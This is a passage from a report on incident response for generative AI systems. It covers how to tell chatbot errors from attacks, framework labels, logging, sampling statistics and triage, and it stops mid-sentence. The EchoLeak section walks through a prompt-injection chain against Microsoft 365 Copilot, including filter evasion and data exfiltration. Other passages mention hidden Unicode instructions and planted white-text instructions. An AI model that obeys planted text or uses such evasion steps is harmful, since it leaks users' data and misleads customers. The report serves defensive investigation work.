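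The AI Safety Institute sets a threshold by tying incidents to the risk tolerance of society or the organisation, but its definition could exclude foreseeable failures because it covers behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards "in unexpected ways". The legal research assistant invented a case in 41 of 50 trial answers before launch, so its operator had every reason to expect another invented case. A strict reader could therefore deny that the lawyer's false citation was an incident. An organisation can avoid this problem by dropping "unexpected" and asking whether the output caused or threatened harm.

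According to the same approach book, staff may not recognise an AI incident as one when it happens. The ordinary security process often detects it as a cybersecurity incident, and only later analysis points to the AI system. In the insurer's case the order could be reversed, with a complaint about a wrong answer becoming a security investigation once somebody finds a planted sentence.

The frameworks' definitions of an incident cover more events than their procedures do. After its general chapters, OWASP gives event-specific guidance on attacks on AI systems, supply chains and third-party model providers. CoSAI's six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, several forms of injected or poisoned content, and the abuse of cloud credentials. OWASP's definition of an incident includes benign failures, but none of its event-specific chapters is devoted to them.

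CoSAI comes closer in a summary list of incident types, which groups "unexpected/harmful outputs" with model drift (a decline in accuracy as the world changes) and adversarial evasion (crafting an input to get past a filter). The grouping is practical for someone watching a dashboard, where all three can look alike. But an investigator who puts the plumber answer in that group still has to determine whether there was an attacker.

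### Which of OWASP's indicators need a baseline

The OWASP guide's most concrete help with diagnosis is a list of warning signs of AI compromise and of ordinary cyber compromise for each of four layers of an AI system. The model layer is the model and its training data. The implementation layer is the code and interfaces that build and serve the model. The system layer is the surrounding storage and computing equipment, and the runtime layer is the live exchange of inputs and outputs.

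The table sorts a selection of these signs by what an investigator would have to compare them with.

| Layer | Signs that need earlier measurements | Signs that need a rule or a saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sudden drop in accuracy; shift in behaviour after retraining | Model file that no longer matches its checksum |
| Implementation | Spike in queries that could serve to copy the model | Unexpected change to code; component from an unverified supplier |
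| System | Unusually heavy use of processors; sudden large data transfers | Access by an unauthorised user; container trying to run with administrator rights |
| Runtime | Rapid increase in unusual requests | Confidential data in an answer; harmful output outside the system's purpose |

A responder can use the signs in the right-hand column on the first day if someone has kept the old checksum or written the rule. The signs in the middle column require a baseline. For example, an operator cannot notice a sudden drop in the system's accuracy without an earlier accuracy figure from scoring its answers to comparable questions.

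Even then, a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of a change. Suppose the insurer asks its chatbot 100 randomly chosen questions each week and the number of correct answers falls from 92 to 88. If the chatbot's true accuracy stayed at 90% throughout, the two scores would still differ by four or more about 40% of the time. A drop too large to attribute to chance would not identify the cause.

The lists also cover only compromise, a gap that matters more for the insurer than the missing measurements. OWASP has one heading for signs that an attacker has interfered with the AI and another for signs that an attacker has interfered with the computers around it, but none for a system that is running as built and has produced something false. Because "harmful output outside the system's purpose" appears under AI compromise, a responder could record a non-malicious failure as evidence of an attack.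 The guide says elsewhere that a model can mislead a user without any attacker, and a team that adopts the lists should add a third heading for that possibility.

The two lists also overlap. A model file that fails its checksum is listed, in slightly different words, as a sign of both AI compromise and cyber compromise. This is reasonable, because an intruder may well have used ordinary stolen credentials to replace the model. But it means investigators cannot determine how the attacker got in from the layer in which a sign appears.

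### What an attack catalogue records

Investigators mostly name attacks using catalogues kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its ATT&CK catalogue describes the techniques attackers use in conventional computer systems and groups them by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining a first foothold or getting data out. The entry for phishing (T1566) describes the technique, gives examples of groups that have used it, and includes advice on prevention and detection.

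MITRE's ATLAS catalogue follows the same plan for attacks on AI systems. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, with separate sub-entries for text an attacker types directly and text an attacker hides in content the model reads. CoSAI matches ATLAS techniques to five common system designs, from a basic language model to an agent with its own document search, so a responder can start with the entries that apply to their system.

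The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists risks, and each entry describes a weakness, its likely consequences and ways to prevent it. Some entries, such as LLM01 (prompt injection), require an attacker. LLM09 (misinformation) covers false output that people rely on, whatever produced it. An incident report labeled only "OWASP LLM09" therefore describes the harm without attributing it to an attack.

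To map evidence to ATT&CK or ATLAS, an investigator records what the evidence shows someone did, finds the tactic that matches the purpose of the action, and chooses the narrowest technique the evidence supports. If the insurer finds white text on a help page telling the model to recommend the plumbing firm, and the logs show that the page was in the customer's context, the entry for indirect prompt injection fits. The answer that named the firm is not enough evidence on its own, because the model might have given it without that text.

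Investigators should also record which edition they used. The labels here come from the Top 10's 2025 edition, in which LLM06 means excessive agency, where a system has more permissions or independence than its job requires. In the previous edition, LLM06 meant the disclosure of sensitive information. MITRE also regularly adds techniques to its catalogues and rewrites old ones, so an ATLAS label without a version number may be unclear to someone who reopens the case two years later.

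Software can label an incident before anyone has examined the evidence. OWASP recommends mapping every detection rule to the Top 10 or to one of MITRE's catalogues so that analysts can grasp the impact quickly. In one of its sample rules, more than 50 failed content checks from a single internet address within ten minutes count as prompt injection, and the system suspends the key and alerts the person on call. Suspending the key may be sensible, but the label could be wrong, because a whole office can share one address and a misconfigured filter could reject 50 harmless questions. Copying the label from the alert into the incident report makes a guess built into the rule look like a finding.

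### Three cases

A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. OWASP describes the event as an AI failure rather than a cyber-attack, and labels it LLM09 and LLM06.

Misinformation clearly fits, because the passenger relied on a false statement and lost money. Excessive agency is harder to justify, since the chatbot only answered a question. Nothing in ATLAS applies, because it catalogues attackers' steps and this case had no attacker. Its entries on hallucinations concern people who exploit them, for instance by publishing harmful software under a package name that models tend to invent. An analyst who searched ATLAS for "hallucination" and took the nearest match would add an attacker to the case without any evidence of one.

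Investigators can classify this harm with confidence even though they know rather little about its technical cause. OWASP attributes the answer to hallucination, but an outdated document or a badly written script could also have misled the passenger, and the order to pay compensation does not distinguish between these causes. The chatbot may not even have used a generative model, since the passenger consulted it in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

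EchoLeak is the opposite case. Researchers at the company Aim Security discovered this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and company files, and worked out an attack that exploited it. As OWASP describes it, the attack had these steps:

1. The attacker sends an email worded as though it were instructing the human recipient, which gets it past a filter that looks for instructions to an AI.
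2. Copilot processes the email and follows the text. The recipient does not have to click on anything.
3. The email supplies a link whose address has room for extra data, and sensitive information from Copilot's context goes into it.
4. An unusual way of formatting the link avoids the safeguard that removes suspicious links.
5. Quirks in SharePoint and Teams, two other Microsoft products, defeat a browser protection that restricts where a page can connect, and the data leave the company.

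Microsoft has fixed the weakness, which received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and no customer data were compromised.

The researchers designed the attack, so they knew there was one, and an investigator can map each step to a framework entry. The email counts as indirect prompt injection in ATLAS and as LLM01 in the Top 10. The data in the link match the ATLAS entry for data leakage and LLM02, the disclosure of sensitive information. Sending the data out of the company falls under the ATT&CK tactic of exfiltration.

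OWASP adds LLM04, data and model poisoning. This label is debatable because the email changed neither the model nor its training data. It fits only if planting text where Copilot will read it counts as poisoning. Competent analysts could agree on every fact and still disagree about the label, which is tolerable when the facts are known, and the label doesn't affect what Microsoft had to repair.

Suppose a real company had suffered this attack and its investigator had only Copilot's reply, which contained a strange link. The reply would justify the label LLM02, but to apply LLM01 the investigator would also need the email and a record showing that Copilot had read it. To show that data had left, they would need a record of the outgoing connection.

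The insurer's false answer about the plumber shows what happens when that evidence is missing. The responder can apply LLM09 within minutes, because the policy contains no such condition. Several other labels are possible, but each depends on evidence the responder has yet to find. LLM01 would require an instruction somewhere in the context. LLM08, which covers weaknesses in how a system indexes and searches its documents, might fit if the search had fetched another product's terms. LLM03, supply chain, might fit if somebody had tampered with the model before the insurer received it.

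The catalogue is valuable as a list of places to look. After consulting it, a responder who had thought only of the help pages might also check the component that searches them and the notes the chatbot keeps from earlier conversations. A responder who finds a planted sentence can name the technique, look up known countermeasures and compare the case with others.

If the search turns up nothing, the catalogue can't explain why. There may have been no attack, or the web page with the planted sentence may have changed before the insurer saved a copy. Every technique in ATLAS describes an adversary's behaviour, so there is no entry for "the model made this up", and an incident form with a compulsory ATLAS field would push the responder into choosing an attack. The accurate entry is "technique not established", with LLM09 for the harm.

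In OWASP's sequence, the team must determine whether an event is an adversarial attack or a malfunction before declaring an incident and scoring its severity. OWASP gives this instruction in a single line, with no test for telling the two apart. If the event is an attack, the team then uses ATLAS to identify the technique. Finding a matching technique does not prove that an attack occurred, because ATLAS contains techniques that would explain almost any bad answer.

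### Testing a combined framework

In 2026, Tuscano and Pagna Disso tried to combine the two kinds of framework in GenAI-IRF, published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*. They identified six recurring types of generative AI incident and wrote a playbook aligned with ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10, revision 3 of the NIST guide and NIST AI 600-1, a profile of generative AI risks. To measure whether it helps, they used simulated scenarios and reviews by AI-security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies.

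The evaluation produced an agreement score of κ = 0.88. This statistic, kappa, corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

where *p_o* is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. If two raters used six categories equally often, they would agree by chance on one case in six, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they actually agreed on 90% of cases. By the usual conventions that is very high.

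A company can count its prompt injections, or compare them with another company's, only if analysts label the same event the same way. But kappa does not measure whether the raters are right. If a playbook taught everyone to label an invented policy clause as prompt injection, agreement and the number of wrong findings would both rise.

The framework also scored 86.4 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Usability researchers commonly treat 68 as average, so the participants evidently found the playbook easy to use. Tuscano and Pagna Disso also report faster incident resolution than with their reference procedures. That is encouraging for a team with no AI playbook, although a responder can close a case quickly by settling on the wrong cause.

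Any study based on simulated scenarios has a further limitation. Whoever writes a scenario decides what happened and which traces participants can find. With a real complaint, the log may be missing, two causes may have acted together, or the model may have produced by accident the same sentence an attacker would have planted. The insurer also cannot use the scenarios to estimate what share of its own false answers come from attacks, because the designers choose the mix of causes.

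A harder test would use real incidents whose causes investigators had established independently, along with benign failures that looked like attacks and a few unexplained cases. It would measure how often responders named the right cause and how often they acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient.

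## Preparing logs and reference measurements before an incident

Much of the evidence needed to tell an error from an attack has to be recorded before a complaint arrives. Saul (2025) makes this case in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, slides published by NIST, drawing on his experience managing the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers with security incidents. He finds that the fastest teams had prepared better but did not have more tools or people. Customers often have no record of their AI systems' prompts, answers or model versions. They also lose track of the accounts and keys these systems use, and have to work out during the crisis what to switch off. The slides give no figures, so they don't show how much time preparation saves.

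The insurer can prepare by measuring how its chatbot behaves when nothing seems wrong and recording enough of each conversation to reconstruct it later. The measurements only partly replace the missing baseline.

### Test prompts and failure rates

The simplest reference is a fixed set of test prompts that the insurer runs on a schedule. The set might contain 200 questions about leaks, claims and cancellations, each paired with the policy clause that a correct answer should reflect. Because answers vary from run to run, staff should run the set several times before launch. They should keep the raw answers as well as the scores, so that a responder can use them to count things the insurer had no reason to count before the complaint, such as how often its chatbot named a plumbing firm.

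It helps to run the set in two ways, once through the whole chatbot, with its document search and filters, and once as saved contexts sent straight to the model. If only the whole chatbot's answers change, the insurer should first check its own documents, prompt and software. If the answers to the saved contexts also change, the provider has probably changed the model or how it is served.

Testing the model alone would have missed the faults behind a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in spring 2026. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), reports that the company traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, including a caching bug and a single line in the system prompt that lowered an evaluation score by 3%. Developers who called the model directly were unaffected. InfoQ (2026) reports that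 Anthropic detected none of the three through its internal evaluations or its staff's use of the product.

Anthropic's evaluations had also missed the 2025 infrastructure faults described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can therefore pass a system even when its users notice mistakes along the way. Steady scores show that the system still handles the test prompts about as well as before, but not that it handles other questions as well. If the planted sentence affects only answers about burst pipes, the test set needs a question about burst pipes to detect it.

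The insurer should keep a separate failure rate for each type of request, because the overall rate can change even when the chatbot hasn't. For example, the chatbot might get 4% of claims questions wrong but only 0.1% of questions about opening hours. In a normal week, when a tenth of the questions concern claims and the rest concern opening hours, the overall rate is 0.49%. After a storm, when half concern claims, it rises to 2.05%, which might lead a responder who saw only the overall rate to look for an attacker.

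### Written rules and hard limits

Test prompts cover only a sample of the system's behaviour, but the insurer can check every live answer against written rules. Each set of rules needs a version number and a date so a responder can tell which rules applied when the customer asked the question.

If another model does the checking, its mistakes distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 0.5% of answers state a false condition, and the checking model catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the good answers. In 10,000 answers, it flags 45 bad ones and about 100 good ones. The insurer would record a failure rate of almost 1.5%, about three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged answers would be wrong. An update to the checking model could also make the measured rate jump even if the chatbot stayed the same. Staff therefore need to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged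 answers to learn how often the checking model errs.

Investigators don't need such an estimate to check hard limits on tools, because a single £500 payment in the bank records shows that a £200 limit failed or that somebody bypassed it. A blocked attempt is weaker evidence, because an honest customer may have asked for £500. A limit also covers only the action it was written for, so five payments of £199 would pass unless the insurer also capped the daily total.

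The insurer has to know which accounts its chatbot uses before it can limit their access. Saul recommends a current list of every non-human identity, including service accounts, access keys and the credentials that agents use with one another. The list should give each identity's permissions, normal behaviour, business function and human owner. If the chatbot's account opens the payroll database, a responder can then see at once that it should not have. The responder would still need a baseline to detect that the account had read more customer files than usual.

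### How many samples a comparison needs

A test with no failures only limits how high the true failure rate is likely to be. If that rate is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. With 600 samples and no failures, the limit is about 0.5%. An insurer that handles 100,000 similar questions a year could still give about 500 bad answers.

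Running the same prompts repeatedly weakens the guarantee further. Ten runs of 60 prompts produce 600 answers, but if each prompt either always fails or never fails, the insurer in effect has only 60 samples, and the limit rises to about 5%. The insurer needs a range of questions to learn about its customers' experience and repeated runs to learn how the system handles a particular question, and it should report the two results separately.

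Detecting a change takes far more samples. To compare an earlier failure rate *p*₁ with a later rate *p*₂, the approximate number needed on each side is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 0.5% to 1.0%, the formula gives about 4,700 samples each before and after the change. An insurer that took only 600 before launch cannot collect the rest later unless it can rebuild the old system exactly.

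Large changes take far fewer samples to detect. Detecting a jump from 2% to 10% takes about 140 samples on each side, which a small team could collect every night. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800. If the insurer tests 20 types of request every week at the 5% level, it should expect an average of one false alarm a week, so it should repeat the test before acting on a surprising result.

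For rare and severe outputs, the required sample sizes become impractical. To show that a dangerous answer occurs less than once in 100,000 responses, a team would need about 300,000 samples without a failure. To detect a doubling from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, it would need about 2.4 million samples in each of the two sets being compared. Teams can find such failures faster by writing prompts designed to provoke them, but the failure rate on those prompts doesn't apply to ordinary customers.

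The first appearance of a severe output is also poor evidence that something has changed. A system that has always produced such outputs at a rate of one in 100,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one in its first 100,000 responses. The operator needs hard limits on what a bad output can do, checks on live answers, and logs good enough to investigate a single case.

### What a log has to contain

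Saul suggests choosing log fields according to what an investigation would need, whereas teams often choose the fields their software already produces. For each business function, a team writes down the questions it would have to answer, the log that holds each answer and the search that retrieves it. Analysts then practise retrieving the evidence in a simulated incident. The table applies this idea to the insurer's chatbot.

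| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Full assembled context | Did a false condition or planted instruction reach the model? |
| Model name and version; system prompt and configuration versions | Is this the same system that the insurer tested? |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and any random seed | Which settings should a replay use? |
| Identifier, version and digest of each retrieved document | Which text did the search fetch, and has anyone changed it since? |
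| Tool calls, inputs, results, errors and approvals | What did the system do, and who allowed it? |
| Filter decisions and filter version | Did a filter miss the output, or did it flag an output that still got through? |
| Raw model output and the text the customer saw | Did the model write the false statement, or did other software alter its answer? |
| User, service account and session identifiers | Who made the request, and with what permissions? |
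| Time of each step | What happened first, and which other customers might have received the same answer? |

The context is the easiest item to lose. Software assembles it for a single response, and it usually disappears with the request unless the serving software saves it (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*). Saving only the customer's question and the chatbot's answer would miss the planted sentence. The raw output matters too, since replaying the context may never reproduce it.

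Logs need to record failed tool calls as well as successful ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that looks up order histories before giving advice. When the lookup service limits the number of requests, the agent gives generic advice. If the log included only successful calls, that advice would look like the model's mistake. Ezell and colleagues also want logs to include any reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Investigators can use this text for leads, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

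A model's version name shows only what the provider reported. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "model version attestation" to mean a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, configuration and documents used to produce it. Until providers offer this, the insurer can record both the version it requested and the version the provider returned, and run its test prompts often enough to notice a large discrepancy.

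Investigators also need a way to tell whether anyone has edited the log. For models that run on a user's own computer, *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) suggests chaining the entries, so that each contains a digest of the previous one. Changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone with full control of the log could rebuild the whole chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest digest to a system that the log's administrators can't alter. Chaining also doesn't reveal events that the software never recorded.

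### Shared logging conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, has the nearest thing to a common format. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines field names for the requested and returned models, sampling settings, messages, document searches and tool calls. With shared names, an investigator can search logs from several products without first translating each product's field names.

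OpenTelemetry tells software makers not to capture system instructions, inputs or outputs unless the operator opts in, because the text is often sensitive and bulky. Capturing retrieved documents, tool inputs and tool results is also optional. With the default settings, the insurer could therefore find out when the customer asked and which model answered, but not the text of the question or the answer.

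Opting in still leaves gaps in the logs. Under the OpenTelemetry convention, a record of a retrieved document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it doesn't need a version. If a colleague later rewrites the help page under the same identifier, the log will point to the new text. The insurer should therefore add a version number and a digest to the record, and keep the old text. OpenTelemetry also allows software to truncate long messages, which could remove an instruction near the end of a document.

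The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that, as of August 21, they still had "Development" status and no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists earlier changes, including the replacement of the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An investigator who searches a year of logs for only one of those names could miss entries that use the other, so each log should record which version of the conventions it follows.

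Formal standards are also unfinished. In June 2026, ISO's standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in the final steps before publication. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, which had just gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards body, plans to publish it in May 2027. An operator building a system now has little reason to wait for the final versions, since it can rename log fields later but cannot recover text it never saved.

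### Privacy, cost and retention

Complete logs contain whatever customers type, which for an insurer includes addresses, illnesses and bank details. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* advises organisations to resolve the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident, with compromises on both sides. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) presents a choice between logging only metadata, such as times and model names, and logging the full content.

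Privacy controls can hinder investigations even by the company that runs the model. In the 2025 postmortem that Willison quotes, Anthropic says its controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The insurer could reduce this problem by asking customers who complain for permission to examine the conversation.

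Short retention is the simplest protection, but it can leave an investigator without logs when a complaint arrives late. The customer with the burst pipe may not learn what other plumbers charge until six weeks after the repair, when a log kept for 30 days has already been deleted. Retention needs to be longer than the mean time to detect an incident, which is the threshold Saul advises organisations to check. If detection times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, 37% of incidents take longer than 30 days to detect, and 5% take longer than 90.

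The model provider may not have a copy of the inputs and outputs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. An insurer with such an agreement has to rely on its own logs.

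Redaction removes personal details and keeps the rest of the text. But a tool that masks names and telephone numbers could delete the plumbing firm's name from both the planted sentence and the answer. The insurer could instead replace each name with a consistent code, so an investigator can still see that the same firm appears in both. Someone would have to guard the list that links codes to names.

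The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing a hash of the prompt with its metadata when the full text is too sensitive. An investigator can then hash a prompt the customer supplies and check whether it matches the original, though a single missing space makes the match fail. The investigator can't recover the text from the hash, so it would not help the insurer find a planted sentence that nobody has seen. Hashing also protects short, predictable prompts poorly, because someone with the log can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

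Sealed storage keeps the full text encrypted and separate from the ordinary logs, and investigators need approval to open it. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage with separate access controls for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. Investigators can still lose the evidence if an administrator deletes the key, if approval takes longer than the retention period, or if the ordinary log loses its link to the sealed file. OpenTelemetry's conventions do not yet include a common method for recording these links, but list it as work to be done.

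Sampling saves the most money but is the most harmful to the investigation of a single case. If the insurer keeps a random 1% of conversations, there is a 99% chance that it has no record of the customer's conversation. Even if the planted sentence affected 50 customers, there is a 61% chance that the insurer kept none of their conversations. The same sample may be large enough to estimate the rates of common failures, since 1% of 100,000 conversations is 1,000.

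A mixed policy avoids the worst of these losses. The insurer could seal every conversation for 90 days. After that, it could keep any that involve a complaint, a broken rule or a payment, along with a random sample of the rest, and delete the others. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend a default period that developers can extend when an investigation requires it, and longer storage from the start for risky uses such as financial decisions. The policy must also cover the documents and prompt versions that the logs refer to, because a log that refers to version 12 of a help page is of little use if the insurer has kept only version 15.

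### When to measure again

Reference measurements describe only the system they were taken from, so the insurer should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, system prompt, document search, sampling settings, tools or filters. It should also run a smaller set on a schedule in case the provider makes an unannounced update. Even changes to the prompt's wording should be tested, because a single prompt line made Claude Code perform worse.

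For a small edit to a help page, the insurer can run only the prompts that retrieve that page, and repeat all 4,700 samples only for larger changes. It should test the old version immediately before the change and the new one immediately after. Otherwise, it could mistake the effects of a provider's update between the tests for those of its own change. Customers' questions change over time, so the insurer should add new prompts while keeping a fixed core for comparison with earlier years.

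A reference can also include a fault that was already present. If the planted sentence was on the help page when the insurer first ran its tests, the tests would have recorded the plumber recommendation as normal output, and every later run would match it. Saul asks teams to document where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behaviour. To look for such a compromise, the insurer can have someone check the reference answers against the policy. It can also run the same prompts on documents restored from trusted originals and compare the answers with those from the live retrieval store.

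Updating the reference too readily causes a slower version of the same problem. If a failure rate starts at 0.5% and grows by a tenth each month, it triples in a year. An insurer that replaced its reference every month would need more than 300,000 samples on each side to detect the first month's rise. With the original reference, it would need only about 1,400 on each side to detect the change over the full year.

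## Deciding whether a bad output is an error, a fault or an attack

In triage, responders quickly decide how urgently to act on a case and what to check next. With a generative system, they usually have to do this before they know the cause. They confirm that the system produced the output, judge the harm, look for similar outputs, check recent changes, and search the context for instructions that don't belong there. They then provisionally classify the case as an error, a fault or an attack. They judge the harm before looking for the cause because the cause can take weeks to find, and customers may keep using the system in the meantime.

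### Confirming the output

The insurer's customer may send a screenshot of the answer about the plumber. Anyone can edit a screenshot, or ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence and then crop out the request. The responder should look for the conversation in the log, compare its wording with the screenshot and read the messages before the answer. If the conversation isn't in the log, the responder should keep the complaint open, because the log may be incomplete or the customer may have used a fraudulent copy of the insurer's website.

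Some harmful outputs are genuine but come from somebody's test. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, recounts a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT wrote them. Someone with the illness could have received the same reply, so a responder should treat such a case as a near miss.

### Scoring the harm

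Under OWASP's method, the team scores the incident from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions of impact, and the highest score becomes the overall severity. In OWASP's example, an incident scores 2 for functional impact, 4 for data impact and 1 or 2 for the other three, which makes it critical. Averaging the scores could have given 2 and hidden the data loss. But using the maximum means one disputed score can decide the whole response.

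For a critical incident, OWASP also suggests that the team start containment within 15 minutes, remove the malicious component or root cause within four hours, and restore the service within eight. The insurer can meet the 15-minute deadline by switching off its chatbot. The four-hour deadline is unrealistic when nobody knows the cause, and a team trying to meet it may settle on whichever cause it can fix in time.

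No matrix is sufficient on its own. Microsoft points out that inaccurate medical information differs from an inaccurate trivia answer, and that responders learn more from who is affected, and how, than from standard security metrics alone. The insurer's chatbot could do less damage by giving a thousand people the wrong opening hours than by misleading one customer who has water coming through the ceiling and no time to compare plumbers.

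The score should also reflect what the system could have done. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends counting the data and resources a model could reach as well as the actions it took. If the insurer's chatbot can issue refunds, an unexplained sentence about a plumber is more worrying, because whatever influenced the answer might also influence a refund. GitLab's *Security Incident Severity and Priority Matrix* also raises the urgency if the incident is still going on, and staff adjust the priority as conditions change.

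An unknown cause is not a reason to lower an incident's severity rating. Suppose an isolated error would cost the insurer's customers £2,000 in total, and a planted sentence that is still on a help page would cost them £200,000. If the responder thinks there is a 10% chance of a planted sentence, the expected loss is £21,800, nearly 11 times the cost of an isolated error. Rating the case "low" until somebody proves an attack ignores most of that risk. But an unknown cause does not always justify a rating of 4. A wrong answer about opening hours is still minor if the chatbot can only answer questions.

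Scoring severity before deciding whether there was an attack is safer than OWASP's sequence, which does the reverse. OWASP's scoring method allows this order because its dimensions measure impact, which a team can estimate without knowing the cause.

### Similar outputs and recent changes

The responder should next find out whether other customers received the same answer. Searching for the plumbing firm's name will find exact repeats, but the responder should also look for answers that state the false condition in other words. The number of such answers should then be compared with the number of customers who asked about burst pipes, because ten in a week is a much higher rate if 20 customers asked than if 5,000 did.

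Breaking down the count of bad answers by source, server and date can narrow the search. If the bad answers all drew on one help page, that page is probably the cause, whether somebody planted text there or a colleague made a mistake. If they all came from one server or region, that suggests a fault in the serving system. If answers to all kinds of question changed on the same day, that suggests a new model or prompt.

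The responder then lists what changed shortly before the first bad answer, starting with the insurer's own documents, prompt and software. A recent change can easily be a coincidence. If the insurer makes three changes a week at random times, there is a 58% chance that at least one falls in the 48 hours before any given complaint, even if none is related to it. A change is more likely to be the cause if the bad answers began when it took effect and appear only in the traffic it reached.

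### Instructions that do not belong

To look for prompt injection, the responder reads everything that entered the context, including retrieved pages and tool results. The responder should search the raw characters, not just the text displayed on the screen. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of Unicode characters that fonts do not display but a language model can still read. An attacker could use them to hide an instruction, so Microsoft's engineers added code that strips them from users' requests.

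Ordinary documents often contain instructions, such as "call an approved plumber before starting repairs", so the responder has to ask who wrote the instruction, whom it addresses and whether the insurer meant it to guide the chatbot. An instruction to the chatbot that the insurer did not intend makes an attack more likely, but only replay can show whether it changed the answer. If the logging software cut long documents short, the instruction may be in the missing text, so failing to find one is weak evidence against an attack.

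### Choosing a provisional class

Investigators should record the evidence for a provisional class and what would change it, so that a colleague who takes over the case does not mistake a first guess for a finding.

| Provisional class | Early evidence for it | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign failure | Samples from before the incident contain the same kind of output at a similar rate | A foreign instruction in the context, or a clear rise above the old rate |
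| Fault | Bad outputs cluster on a server, component or release that is not working as designed | The same outputs just as often where that component is not in use |
| Model change | Answers shift when a new model version, prompt or setting takes effect | The shift remains after a return to the old version |
| Misuse | A user knowingly asked for output that the rules forbid | Signs that somebody else used the account or wrote the request |
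| Attack | Somebody without authority altered the system or planted text that reached the model | Proof that the person had permission, or the same output just as often without the text |
| Unknown | Records are missing or fit several classes | A recovered log or document, or a new set of runs |

After the first hour, the insurer's entry might read "unknown". The responder has confirmed the answer in the log and learned that a help page changed two days before the conversation, but has not yet recovered the old text. If that text contains an instruction to recommend the plumbing firm, the responder changes the class to "attack". If the old page is harmless and the false condition appears in new runs about as often as it did in the pre-launch samples, the responder changes the class to "benign failure". The entry should also record who will recover the page and by when.

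Organisations sort incidents differently depending on how they will use the labels. *Expect the unexpected*, a slide presentation by Kumakaw from Google's Trust & Safety group, uses three categories: ordinary cybersecurity incidents; AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic, such as hallucinations; and cyber incidents with an AI connection, such as prompt injection. These categories help a large company decide which teams to call. The answer about the plumber could belong to either of the last two, just as it could belong to either of NIST's two proposed categories, so the insurer would have to call both teams until it knew more.

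### The AWS method

AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* describes the technical checks in more detail. It has responders examine access, changes to the surrounding infrastructure, changes to the AI components, changes to data stores, invocation (the prompts sent to the model and its responses), private data, and agency (the application's ability to take actions).

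In its worked example, an intruder uses credentials left in a public code repository. The intruder explores the AI service, requests access to more models, removes the guardrails and uploads false information to the document store the application searches. The application also has broader access to Amazon's email service than it needs, so the intruder could use it to send spam. The responder can trace many of these steps in the account's activity log, but cannot see what the intruder asked the models or how they replied, because nobody had turned on invocation logging. This logging is off by default on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models.

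The method works well here because the owner knows which accounts are supposed to change a guardrail or a document. AWS also tells responders to check whether anyone tampered with the logging. The insurer should do this before it treats an empty log as reassuring.

However, the method assumes a security event, so it has no step for checking whether one occurred. Suppose a colleague at the insurer copies a paragraph from the plumbing firm's website into a help page without noticing an instruction hidden in it. The colleague has permission to edit the page, so a check for unauthorised changes would find nothing wrong. AWS's review of the model's inputs might catch the instruction if the log included retrieved text. If the model instead invented the condition, the responder could complete all seven checks and still have no explanation. The insurer would do best to use AWS's questions to check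 for changes and foreign instructions, and keep its own steps for harm, similar outputs and benign failure.

### Why most attack alerts are false

Many operators also run detectors that flag possible attacks. Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 50 are attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. That produces about 50 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 200 is correct. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes roughly 840 hours.

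The general formula is

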